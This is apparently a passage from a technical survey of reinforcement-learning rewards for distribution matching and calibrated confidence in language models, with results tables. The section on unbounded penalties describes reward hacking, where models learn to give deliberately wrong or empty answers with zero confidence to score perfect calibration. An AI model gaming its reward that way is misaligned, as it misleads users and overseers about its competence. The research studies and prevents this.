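Suppose the target is 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/4 for C, and eight rollouts produce A six times, B twice and C never. The table gives each rollout's reward before and after GRPO subtracts the group's average. The group score here is minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target probabilities and the sampled frequencies.

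| Rule | Reward, each A | Reward, each B | Reward, C | Credit, each A | Credit, each B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the group | −0.25 | −0.25 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error | −0.25 | 0 | none | −0.06 | +0.19 |
| Forward KL | −0.33 | 0 | none | −0.08 | +0.25 |
| Reverse KL | −0.41 | 0 | none | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.09 | 0 | none | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| Witness advantage | −0.43 | +0.21 | none | −0.16 | +0.48 |

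C is furthest below its target, but no rule rewards it because no rollout answered C. Forward KL would in principle give C an unlimited reward, but here it gives none. B receives the positive credit instead, although its share is exactly on target. C gains only because lowering A's probability frees some for the other answers, and C's portion is proportional to its current probability, which is small.

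This does little harm while C is still common. If the model produces C 25% of the time, a group of eight responses misses it only 10% of the time, and other groups correct the error. If C has fallen to 2%, a group misses it 85% of the time. Some of Kulkarni and colleagues' runs pushed a wanted category below 2% of responses. When all the responses in a group fall in one category, they get the same reward for matching, so the matching part of the credit is zero.

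The choice of divergence matters less in this example than it appears to in the table. MaD-RL keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which, with only two categories in the group, makes the credits −0.58 for A and +1.73 for B under all five working rules. Arabi and colleagues leave out this division.

### The bias from subtracting the group's average

Subtracting the group's average reward is harmless if each response's reward depends only on that response. In distribution matching, each additional A lowers the reward of every other A, which lowers the group's average. Subtracting this lower average gives the additional A more credit. Arabi and colleagues show that this effect pushes the model to concentrate on fewer outcomes.

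For the target above, training with groups of eight rollouts would settle at probabilities of 0.53, 0.24 and 0.24 with the witness advantage, or 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22 if each rollout were also included in its own count. With the 64 rollouts that Arabi and colleagues use, the total variation distance from the target is at most 0.016.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove a general version for any reward that depends on the rest of the group. They call this a tournament because each response gains by beating the others instead of by improving the group. With two responses per prompt, the reward for variety disappears. Both responses receive the same penalty if they agree and none if they differ, so subtracting the group's mean reward cancels the penalty and leaves only the part of the reward that favors the target's most common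 outcome.

They predicted that GRPO with two rollouts would therefore collapse onto the majority answer on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions paired with the share of real respondents who chose each answer. The squared error rose from 0.20 in the untrained 9-billion-parameter model to 0.49 after training.

Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the group size times the change it makes to the group's mean reward. This reduced the error to 0.08. It needs no additional model calls for rewards based only on comparisons between pairs of responses. For the witness advantage with eight rollouts, a simpler correction is to multiply the frequency F by 7/6 before subtracting it from the target.

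The c(a) − p(a) reward has the same bias if p(a) is estimated from the group. With eight rollouts, the model would settle at 0.73 instead of 0.70 in the 70/30 class. The bias doesn't arise when the program reads p(a) directly from the model, as Gan and colleagues did with SanSi.

### How closely the trained models match

Training with the witness advantage reduced the probability of heads for the 0.005 coin from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still about eight times too high. The remaining error probably arose because 600 training steps were not enough, or because the model could not fit this coin exactly while also learning 79 other targets with the same parameters. The bias towards concentration can't be the cause, because it would push the probability of heads to zero for a target this small.

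Arabi and colleagues measure error as excess total variation, the distance from the target minus the distance a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. This error fell from 0.477 to 0.101 on the training targets outside one difficult family. It fell by 67% on the same families with new parameters and by 36% on five new families.

Supervised training on the stated probabilities fitted the training targets better than training with the witness advantage, and had a lower error on new parameters (0.094 against 0.161). But it lowered scores by 10 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and by 23 points on IFEval, an instruction-following test. Training with the witness advantage changed the MMLU score by 0.1 points and the IFEval score by 1.6 points.

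Zipf distributions, the difficult family, have many rare outcomes and show why the size of the reward matters as well as its sign. If the reward is only +1 for an underproduced outcome and −1 for an overproduced one, a rare outcome gets +1 when no other rollout has it and −1 when one does, regardless of its target probability. An outcome with a target of 0.001 would rise to about 0.011, the probability at which it appears among 63 other rollouts half the time. The median distance on Zipf targets ended at 0.60 with signs alone and at 0.10 with the full witness.

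Kulkarni and colleagues tested the harder case in which the model must match a distribution and also answer correctly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on two mathematics datasets and one programming dataset. The target distributions covered five natural languages for mathematics and five programming languages for code. One target gave each language a probability of one fifth, and the other, which they call peaked, excluded two languages and gave the remaining three a third each. The reward was a weighted sum of correctness and matching, with a weight of 10% to 45% on matching. The model initially had a strong preference for English and Python, so they first fine-tuned it on correct solutions in all five languages.

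Training on correctness alone concentrated solutions in Chinese on one mathematics dataset, in Spanish on the other, and mostly in Python on the programming problems. The model originally preferred neither Chinese nor Spanish, so training seems to have amplified whatever small advantage a language had. Every configuration with the uniform target matched it better than the best RLVR run did. The table gives median accuracy over the four weights and three seeds, and the remaining Jensen–Shannon divergence on the peaked target.

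| Dataset | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, matching | Peaked target: reverse KL | Peaked target: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% | 0.0064 | 0.0218 |
| MATH | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% | 0.0065 | 0.0291 |
| CodeContests | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% | 0.0059 | 0.0949 |

Across the divergences and targets, accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with RLVR. Part of this gap comes from the instruction, because the peaked target forbids Python and C++, the model's strongest programming languages. Kulkarni and colleagues can't tell how large that part is, because each trained model chooses which problems to solve in which language. Accuracy ranged from 0.2 points lower to 10.4 points higher than that of the model before reinforcement learning.

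Reverse KL matched the target best in five of the six combinations of dataset and target. Squared error did poorly on the peaked target, which is consistent with its fading penalty for unwanted categories. In a simpler task with no correctness reward, the model chose one of five valid answers, such as the names of the oceans. Forward KL matched best on every measure in this task, but it produced more invalid answers than squared error. Changing the weight on matching affected the fit about as much as changing the divergence, so these rankings may not hold for other tasks.

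### Fine-tuning on mathematical distributions

A developer who can write down the target distribution can train a model to match it without reinforcement learning. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on prompts that ask for one random number from a named distribution.

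They compared two kinds of training example. In the soft-target version, they list the valid numbers with their probabilities and calculate the correct distribution for each next token. If the target is 12 with probability 0.2, 15 with 0.3 and 20 with 0.5, and each digit is a token, the first digit should be 1 half the time and 2 half the time. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.6. In the hard-target version, they draw numbers from the distribution and train the model on them in the ordinary way. Both versions use the log score as their loss, so the expected loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the target. The hard-target version used about ten times as many updates, but the two versions did equally well when trained for the same number.

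Baldelli and colleagues trained the models on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 others. The error, meaning the typical distance samples would have to move to fit the target, fell by a median factor of two to four. The effect carried over to ordinary-language requests for a random city or animal, where the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose by one to two orders of magnitude. Some models became worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic. Together with the losses that Arabi and colleagues saw from supervised training, this suggests that teaching a model to sample can weaken its other abilities, though how much varies with the model and the setup.

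### Where the target comes from

When a user's prompt states the odds, a well-matched model samples answers in those proportions. For a fair coin, its samples have the highest semantic entropy possible with two answers, though neither answer is wrong. Baldelli and colleagues state that by calibration they mean agreement with a target distribution, not a model's uncertainty about its knowledge.

In one test, Arabi and colleagues come closer to calibration in the forecasting sense. They removed the stated probabilities from prompts, so the model had to work out the odds from details such as the balls in an urn. The error still fell by 56% to 69%. A model that answers "red" as often as the next ball will be red is calibrated like a weather forecaster. But the prompt contains everything needed to find those odds, so training on such prompts doesn't teach the model which of its remembered facts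 are wrong.

GAPO's target is uniform over the valid options, so its semantic entropy for a question with K options is ln K, whether or not the model knows the subject. This suits requests such as "name an ocean". Applied to all four options of a multiple-choice question with one right answer, the same target would reduce accuracy to 25%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, reward variety without specifying a target distribution. They multiply each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. On a test of open-ended prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave an average of 5.28 distinct answers before training, 2.08 after ordinary GRPO and 5.49 after training with their reward. Quality scores also improved. But the method rewards variety equally whether or not the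 model is unsure, so varied answers don't indicate that the model is likely to be wrong.

**Equal shares for all correct answers.** *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proposes a target that divides all the probability equally among the correct answers. One justification is that equal shares are more robust if later conditions rule out a correct answer. If a model gives four correct answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, ruling one out could leave as little as 0.3 of its probability on correct answers, whereas equal shares would leave 0.75. The other justification is that a 0/1 reward with a small entropy bonus leads to the same target.

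Here the target spread depends on how many correct answers a question has. It is zero for a question with one correct answer, even if the model is likely to get it wrong, and widest for the question about French rivers, which the model finds easy. Semantic entropy would then rank the questions by uncertainty in the wrong order.

Arabi and colleagues describe FlowRL, a 2026 method, as training a model to match a distribution determined by a scalar reward. In the simplest version, an answer with twice the reward should appear twice as often. The spread of sampled answers reflects the chance of error if rewards are proportional to each answer's chance of being right, but otherwise it may not. If a reward model scores two answers 8 and 6 out of 10, their target shares are 0.57 and 0.43, whatever their chances of being right. Adding 10 to both scores keeps their order and difference the same but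 changes the shares to 0.53 and 0.47.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2021), change a model's distribution as little as possible while making it satisfy a constraint. If the constraint is that every output must be good, the target is the base model's distribution with the bad outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. For example, if a model asked to name a French river answers the Seine 60% of the time, the Loire 30% and a wrong river 10%, the target is 67% for the Seine and 33% for the Loire. Korbak and colleagues (2022) used this kind of target to stop a model from losing other abilities during fine-tuning.

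*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that RLVR implicitly has a similar target. An ideal update with a 0/1 reward multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses by the same factor, so the proportions among them stay fixed. The target is therefore the current model's distribution restricted to correct responses.

The proportions drift because the current model changes with every update and each update relies on a finite sample. If a model were repeatedly refitted to only eight of its own answers, the chance that two answers differ would fall by an eighth on average with each refit, though random variation would sometimes widen the distribution. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeated updates of this kind lower expected entropy, even if training penalizes every sample equally. The base model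 that Khalifa and colleagues use doesn't drift this way because it is fixed.

Of the targets in this list, only the restricted target can produce calibration, and whether it does depends on the divergence. In the 70/30 class, each question has one correct answer, and its target gives that answer a probability of 1. The correct answer is A on 70% of the questions and B on 30%, but the model can't tell the questions apart, so it must give A the same share of its samples on all of them. The table gives the share that minimizes each divergence, averaged over the questions.

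| Divergence | Best share of A |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.70 |
| Forward KL | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.82 |
| Reverse KL, with 0.01 in place of zero | 0.86 |
| Reverse KL, with 0.001 in place of zero | 0.94 |

Suppose an answer is correct on 70% of similar questions, and the model is trained against the single correct answer to each. Squared error is then the Brier score and forward KL is the log score, so both have their optimum at a probability of 0.70. Jensen–Shannon divergence and reverse KL aren't proper scores for a single outcome and make the model overconfident. If the target for every question were 70/30 instead, all four would have their optimum at 0.70. Kulkarni and colleagues' good results with reverse KL therefore apply when the developer knows the target distribution, and don't carry over to training on correctness, where the developer sees only one outcome per question.

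Huang and colleagues' analysis leads to a simple way to minimize the forward KL to the restricted model, which is to maximize the average of ln ρ. Here ρ is the chance that a sampled response to a question is correct, and RLVR maximizes the average of ρ itself. In the 70/30 class, the average of ln ρ is the expected log reward, which peaks when the model answers A 70% of the time. The logarithm in effect divides each question's update by ρ, so a question the model gets right one time in eight counts eight times as much as one it always gets right.

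Huang and colleagues treat the two objectives as equivalent for their purposes, because both push the model in the same direction on any single question. For calibration the weighting matters, since the questions with the rarer answer need extra weight to balance the others. Huang and colleagues study the variety of correct responses and don't test whether the logarithm improves calibration. The estimate of ρ is also least reliable for the questions with the rarer answer, where it matters most, because a group with no correct rollout has an estimated success rate of zero and leaves nothing to reinforce.

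## Rewarding confidence stated in the response

With the objectives covered so far, a model's uncertainty shows only in how often it gives each answer, so a user has to sample many answers to the same question to see it. A model can instead state its confidence next to its answer, for example "Paris, 70%". The user then needs only one response, and the sampled answers no longer have to differ when the model is unsure.

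Early work trained models to copy confidence figures that researchers had computed beforehand. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state how likely its answers were to be right, using its measured accuracy on similar questions as the target. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 2 model to write passages with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance", then added a reward for passages that helped a simulated reader give calibrated answers to related questions. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) note in *Rewarding Doubt* that a model trained to copy computed figures can be only as well calibrated as those figures. Most recent methods therefore score the stated confidence against whether the answer was correct.

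### How a stated number can stay calibrated when the samples collapse

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to the 0/1 reward. With their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, lists what might be wrong with its answer and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

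c − (q − c)².

A right answer with a stated confidence of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.91, and a wrong one gets −0.49. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². Because p² rises with p, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability of being right.

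In the 70/30 class, answering "A, 70%" earns 0.49 on average and answering "B, 30%" earns 0.09. A model that answers A with probability x and always states an accurate confidence therefore earns 0.09 + 0.4x on average. The slope is the same as under the 0/1 reward, so RLCR pushes the samples towards A just as strongly. After convergence, every sample is "A, 70%", so the semantic entropy is zero even though the stated confidence is accurate.

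*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this by comparing the two rewards on a medical diagnosis dataset. Three samples from the model trained with RLCR contained about 1.5 different answers on average, against 1.9 for RLVR. The RLCR model's stated confidence was nevertheless better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.02 against 0.34 for the RLVR model.

Compared with a 0/1 reward, RLCR also gives the model less reward for improving on its hardest questions and more for improving on those it already mostly gets right. Raising the probability p of a correct answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward under RLCR, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Either change adds 0.1 under a 0/1 reward.

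### Why an unbounded penalty can reward wrong answers

A model that chooses both the answer and the confidence can make its calibration perfect by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the correctness reward prevents this only if, at every confidence, it is at least the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. Under the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2q, where q is the stated confidence. It is never more than 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just large enough. If the reward were 0.5, an answer with probability p of being right, stated with confidence p, would earn p² − p/2 on average. That is negative when p is between 0 and one half, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0.

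Under the log score, the difference is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0. Adding the log score to a correctness reward of 1 gives an honest answer an expected reward of p minus the entropy of a binary outcome with probability p. At p = 0.5, this is 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. The table gives the best expected reward for an honest answer under each rule.

| Chance that the answer is right | RLCR | Correctness plus log score |
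|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong, confidence 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | +0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | +0.57 |

With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher expected reward than the best honest answer whenever the honest answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Raising the correctness reward to 2 lowers this threshold to 31%, and raising it to 5 lowers it to about 2%, but no finite reward removes it.

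Damani and colleagues tested this on a prediction game. The model saw up to five draws from a five-way lottery with unknown odds and had to predict the next one. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was unsure. After training on 10,000 games with the log score, the model gave this answer almost every time, with 0% accuracy and a perfect ECE of 0. Training with the Brier score instead gave 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02.

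The cheat did not appear when Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA with the log score. Accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 with the Brier score. They think that whether the cheat appears depends on the data and the size of the model. The prompt may matter too, since the lottery prompt explicitly offered the empty answer, while on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), which studies rewards whose correctness term varies with the stated confidence, reports reward hacking through confidence on practical datasets, so the risk extends beyond toy problems.

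### What RLCR changed in practice

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, from which they had removed none, one or both of those needed for the answer, to vary the amount of missing evidence. They used GRPO with 32 responses per prompt and left out the division by the standard deviation, because that step can make a proper scoring rule improper. They then tested the models on held-out HotpotQA questions and on six datasets not used in training, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science.

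| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's accuracy and ECE on HotpotQA add up to 1, so its stated confidence was near 100% on almost every question. The RLCR model's accuracy was 0.9 points lower, a difference smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points on a test of 1,000 questions. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that predicts from the first model's response whether it is right. It nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA, but it requires training and running two models.

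RLCR's results were less favorable in mathematics. Its accuracy was almost the same as RLVR's (72.7% and 72.9%), and ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate classifier also reached 0.10 and ranked answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. RLCR caught up only when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by a stronger model. That version's accuracy outside mathematics was only 43.8%, partly because it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

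Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113, and its HotpotQA ECE rose only to 0.09. Asking the RLVR model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The improvement also depends on the model. For Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced HotpotQA ECE only from 0.36 to 0.23.

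Calibration on unfamiliar questions is still poor, with an ECE of 0.21. Damani and colleagues also sampled several responses per question and added up the confidences of the different answers, only one of which could be right. The sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA, as they should. They were often above 1 on unfamiliar datasets, so the model gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

They report that confidence is fairly stable when the model repeats only the analysis for a fixed solution. Yu and colleagues found that an RLCR-trained model's confidence varies widely among answers with the same meaning, but they sampled whole responses, including the reasoning, and a new chain of thought can change the model's confidence even if it ends in the same answer. The stated confidence is still useful despite this variation. When Damani and colleagues weighted each sample's vote by its confidence,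 accuracy over seven datasets was higher than with a plain majority vote.

### Training the confidence alone

In Rewarding Doubt, Bani-Harouni and colleagues can safely use a log score because the model can't earn more reward by changing its answer. The model first generates an answer, which the training program then treats as fixed. The model next states a confidence from 0 to 10, and the program updates the model using only the log score of that confidence. The method clips the corresponding probability slightly away from 0 and 1 to keep the penalty finite.

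Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on TriviaQA using PPO. The comparison also includes agreement among several samples, the measure that most of the earlier objectives are designed to improve.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model for its confidence | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Agreement among samples | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Classifier on the model's internal activations | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
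| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

After training, the stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among samples and better at ranking answers, and it needs only one response. The advantage is smaller on other models and data. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, ECE stayed at 0.15, although AUROC reached 0.91. On CommonsenseQA, which the Llama model had not trained on, ECE was no better than before training (0.293 against 0.282), while AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. On medical exam questions both improved, with ECE falling from 0.45 to 0.11.

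Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach starting from their RLVR model. When a Brier reward without a correctness term updated the whole response, the model learned to give empty answers with confidence 0, and accuracy fell to zero. When the reward updated only the analysis and the confidence, accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53, far below RLCR's 0.69. They suggest that an RLVR model may be a bad starting point because it has already lost variety, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other. Bani-Harouni and colleagues got a much better AUROC with a model that had not been through that RLVR stage, which is more consistent with the first explanation, but the datasets and algorithms also differ.

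### From a range of risk thresholds to a proper score

Users differ in how much risk they accept. One might want an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and another only if it is at least 95% likely to be right. Wu, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*) call a model behaviorally calibrated if it answers exactly when its chance of being right is above the user's threshold t.

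Wu and colleagues first put a confidence threshold t in the prompt. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −t/(1 − t), which is −1 at a threshold of 0.5 and −9 at 0.9. Answering has a positive expected reward only if the model's chance of being right is greater than t. A model that is 70% sure should answer at a threshold of 0.5, where the expected reward is 0.4, and decline at 0.9, where it is −2. In training, however, the model barely reacted to the threshold, and it declined too often even at a threshold of 0. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that randomly drawn thresholds add to training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) pursues the same goal with a new method, RLEC, on the grounds that a stated confidence still needs an external rule to turn it into a decision.

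Wu and colleagues instead had the model state a confidence q and applied every threshold afterwards. The system answers if t is at most q and declines otherwise. They rescaled the rewards to +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining, then averaged over all thresholds. Suppose that q is 0.7, the answer is right and all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely:

1. For thresholds up to 0.7, the system answers and earns 1. This contributes 0.7 to the average.
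2. For thresholds above 0.7, it declines and earns 2t − 1, which averages 0.7. This contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
3. The total is 0.91, exactly what RLCR gives for a right answer at 0.7.

In general the average is 2cq − q², which is RLCR's reward written differently. Weighting all thresholds equally therefore gives the Brier score, and any other distribution that gives every threshold some weight produces another strictly proper score.

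The derivation also removes the incentive to be wrong on purpose. At each threshold, the best expected reward is the larger of 2p − 1 and 2t − 1. Neither falls as p rises, so the average over thresholds can't fall either, whatever their distribution. Wu and colleagues' second version puts most of the weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, which leads to a clipped log score with a built-in correctness bonus of ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the clipping limit. This bonus is exactly the size that Damani and colleagues' condition requires. If ε is 0.01, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.35 after rescaling, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0.

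They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The table uses a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on the choice of bins.

| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| 0/1 reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Stated confidence, equal weight on thresholds | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
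| Stated confidence, weight on extreme thresholds | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 |
| Value model's prediction | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |

With 100 problems, differences of a few points in accuracy mean little, but the drop in calibration error is large. The trained 4-billion-parameter model ranked its own answers better than GPT-5 did. The best-calibrated confidence estimate in the table is a by-product of PPO, which trains a value model with squared error. Because the reward is 0 or 1, the value model's prediction at the end of a response already estimates the chance that the response is right.

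Wu and colleagues also tested the models on SimpleQA, whose factual questions are very different from the mathematics used in training. They describe the result as on par with frontier models, and the smoothed ECE of 0.459 was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451. But the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so its average stated confidence must have been around 50%. Its AUROC, which rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70, is better evidence that some of the skill transferred. The value model's estimate transferred worse, with a smoothed ECE of 0.665.

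The same reward can train a confidence for each step of a solution, even if only the final answer has a label. One way is to score the product of the steps' confidences, but the product can be low even when the model is overconfident about every step, since ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%. Scoring the lowest step's confidence instead encourages the model to find the weakest step. On BeyondAIME, this method separated right steps from wrong ones better than the product did (AUROC of 0.79 against 0.74).

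### Several answers in one response

A single answer with a confidence of 0.7 gives no information about which other answers might be right. Puri and colleagues therefore train a model to list K different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of listed answers that are right, minus the average Brier penalty over the K confidences. With K = 1, this reward is the same as RLCR's.

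An answer with a chance p of being right contributes at most p − p(1 − p)/K, which rises with p. The best response therefore lists the K most likely answers, each with its true chance of being right. With K = 2, the best response for the 70/30 class is "A, 70%; B, 30%". Every sample would then be identical, but each would contain the full answer distribution.

A program withholds the whole reward if two of the listed answers are the same. It also does so on questions with one right answer if the confidences add up to more than 1. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on three kinds of task:

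- DDXPlus gives a patient's symptoms and history and asks for plausible diagnoses. The reference is a list of several.
- A harder version of HotpotQA removes one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. There is one right answer, but often no way to be sure of it.
- MBPP consists of short programming problems. Each has many correct solutions, so variety there doesn't indicate uncertainty.

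They compared the lists with three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR.

| Dataset | Method | Right answers per set of three | First answer right | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Three samples | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus | One list | 0.77 | 43% | 510 |
| HotpotQA | Three samples | 0.22 | 17% | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA | One list | 0.27 | 19% | 622 |
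| MBPP | Three samples | 0.89 | 27% | 518 |
| MBPP | One list | 1.38 | 48% | 251 |

Their definition of the third column divides the count by three, but the figures make sense only without that division. On HotpotQA, for example, a share of 0.27 would mean that 81% of the lists contained the right answer, whereas Puri and colleagues give a figure below 30%.

A list used 35% to 48% as many tokens as three separate samples, which repeat much of the same reasoning. On DDXPlus and HotpotQA, a list was only slightly longer than a single ordinary response. Unlike separate samples, a list can't be generated in parallel, so the saving in time is smaller than the saving in tokens. Training was also necessary. When Puri and colleagues merely asked the ordinary RLCR model to list three diagnoses, it got 0.49 right per set, fewer than three separate samples did.

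On DDXPlus, the accuracy of the first answer fell by 12 percentage points. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the list, so it doesn't encourage putting the best answer first, although the models mostly did so anyway. Reasoning about three diagnoses may also leave less effort for choosing among them. On MBPP, by contrast, the first answer improved sharply. Part of the added variety on MBPP is superficial, since Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their syntax trees differ. In their example, two of the three "different" programs compare the lengths of two strings.

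The effect on calibration depended on the task. On DDXPlus, the ECE of the first answer's confidence was 0.01 with lists and 0.02 with single answers. On MBPP, both were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.37 for lists and 0.53 for single answers. On HotpotQA, lists were much worse, with an ECE of 0.31 compared with 0.13 for single answers. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, as if one of the listed answers had to be right. The list contained the right answer on only 27% of the questions, so the confidences should have added up to 0.27 on average. The reward penalizes this error, but the model rarely produced lists with low totals, so training had few to reinforce.

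### Teaching a model to describe its own samples

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use only the model and a set of prompts, whereas the methods above need to know which answers are right. They sample several answers per prompt, measure how consistent each one is with the others, and add a matching hedge, such as "possibly" or "likely". Fine-tuning on these texts teaches the model to hedge in proportion to how much its answers vary, while leaving the distribution of answers unchanged. They found that the method was robust to the choice of hedges and also worked with numbers in place of words.

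Eikema and colleagues call the goal faithfulness, which differs from calibration. If a model answers A in 70% of its samples, a faithful hedge conveys 70%, whether or not A is right that often. Nakkiran and colleagues' results suggest that faithfulness and calibration would usually coincide for a base model answering without reasoning, but after RLVR they may not. A model that has collapsed to A on the 70/30 class would be faithful if it stated A with certainty, but it would still be wrong 30% of the time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss this kind of objective in their position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, and point out that training for consistency between a model's outputs often requires no external source of truth. This makes the training easier to apply, but also means that it can't correct an error that the outputs share.

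Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, use a small number of correctness labels to fix the scale. Their method has three stages:

1. They sample several answers to each training question and convert each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compute the von Neumann entropy of the similarities between these lists, which is close to 0 if the answers all mean the same thing and larger if they differ.
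2. They convert the entropy to a probability of error by Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve to questions with known answers.
3. They train the model with GRPO to reason about a fixed answer and state a probability of error u. If the target from the second stage is t, the reward is 1 − |u − t|, except that errors below 0.05 all earn the same.

Absolute error works here because the target is a probability. It isn't a proper score against a right-or-wrong outcome. If an answer is wrong 30% of the time and the model states a probability u of being wrong, the expected absolute error is 0.3 + 0.4u, which is lowest when the model claims to be certain. Replacing single outcomes with estimated probabilities also removes much of the noise, as with the football win rates of Singh and colleagues.

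On held-out questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, training with the entropy target reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ECE from 0.42 to 0.07. Training with a Brier reward against the actual outcomes reduced it to 0.16, though that version ranked answers slightly better (AUROC of 0.83 against 0.82). On GSM8K, which neither version had trained on, ECE was 0.03 with the entropy target and 0.33 with the Brier reward.

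The comparison covers one model and probably understates what a Brier reward can do. Jenane and colleagues describe GRPO as using group-normalized rewards, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes a model trained with a Brier reward overconfident. This doesn't happen when the target is a fixed probability, because the reward then always favors the same confidence. The Brier version also kept the answer fixed and had no correctness term, so it resembles Rewarding Doubt more than RLCR.

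The Platt curve has the same weakness as the hedges if the samples have collapsed. It can correct the overall level of confidence but preserves the order of the questions, so it can't separate questions that all have an entropy of 0. Even when the samples still vary, a model that learns to report their agreement perfectly can predict correctness only as well as that agreement does. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' test on TriviaQA, agreement among samples reached an AUROC of 0.82, while training against correct answers reached 0.86.

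## Making answer frequencies follow the split among human raters

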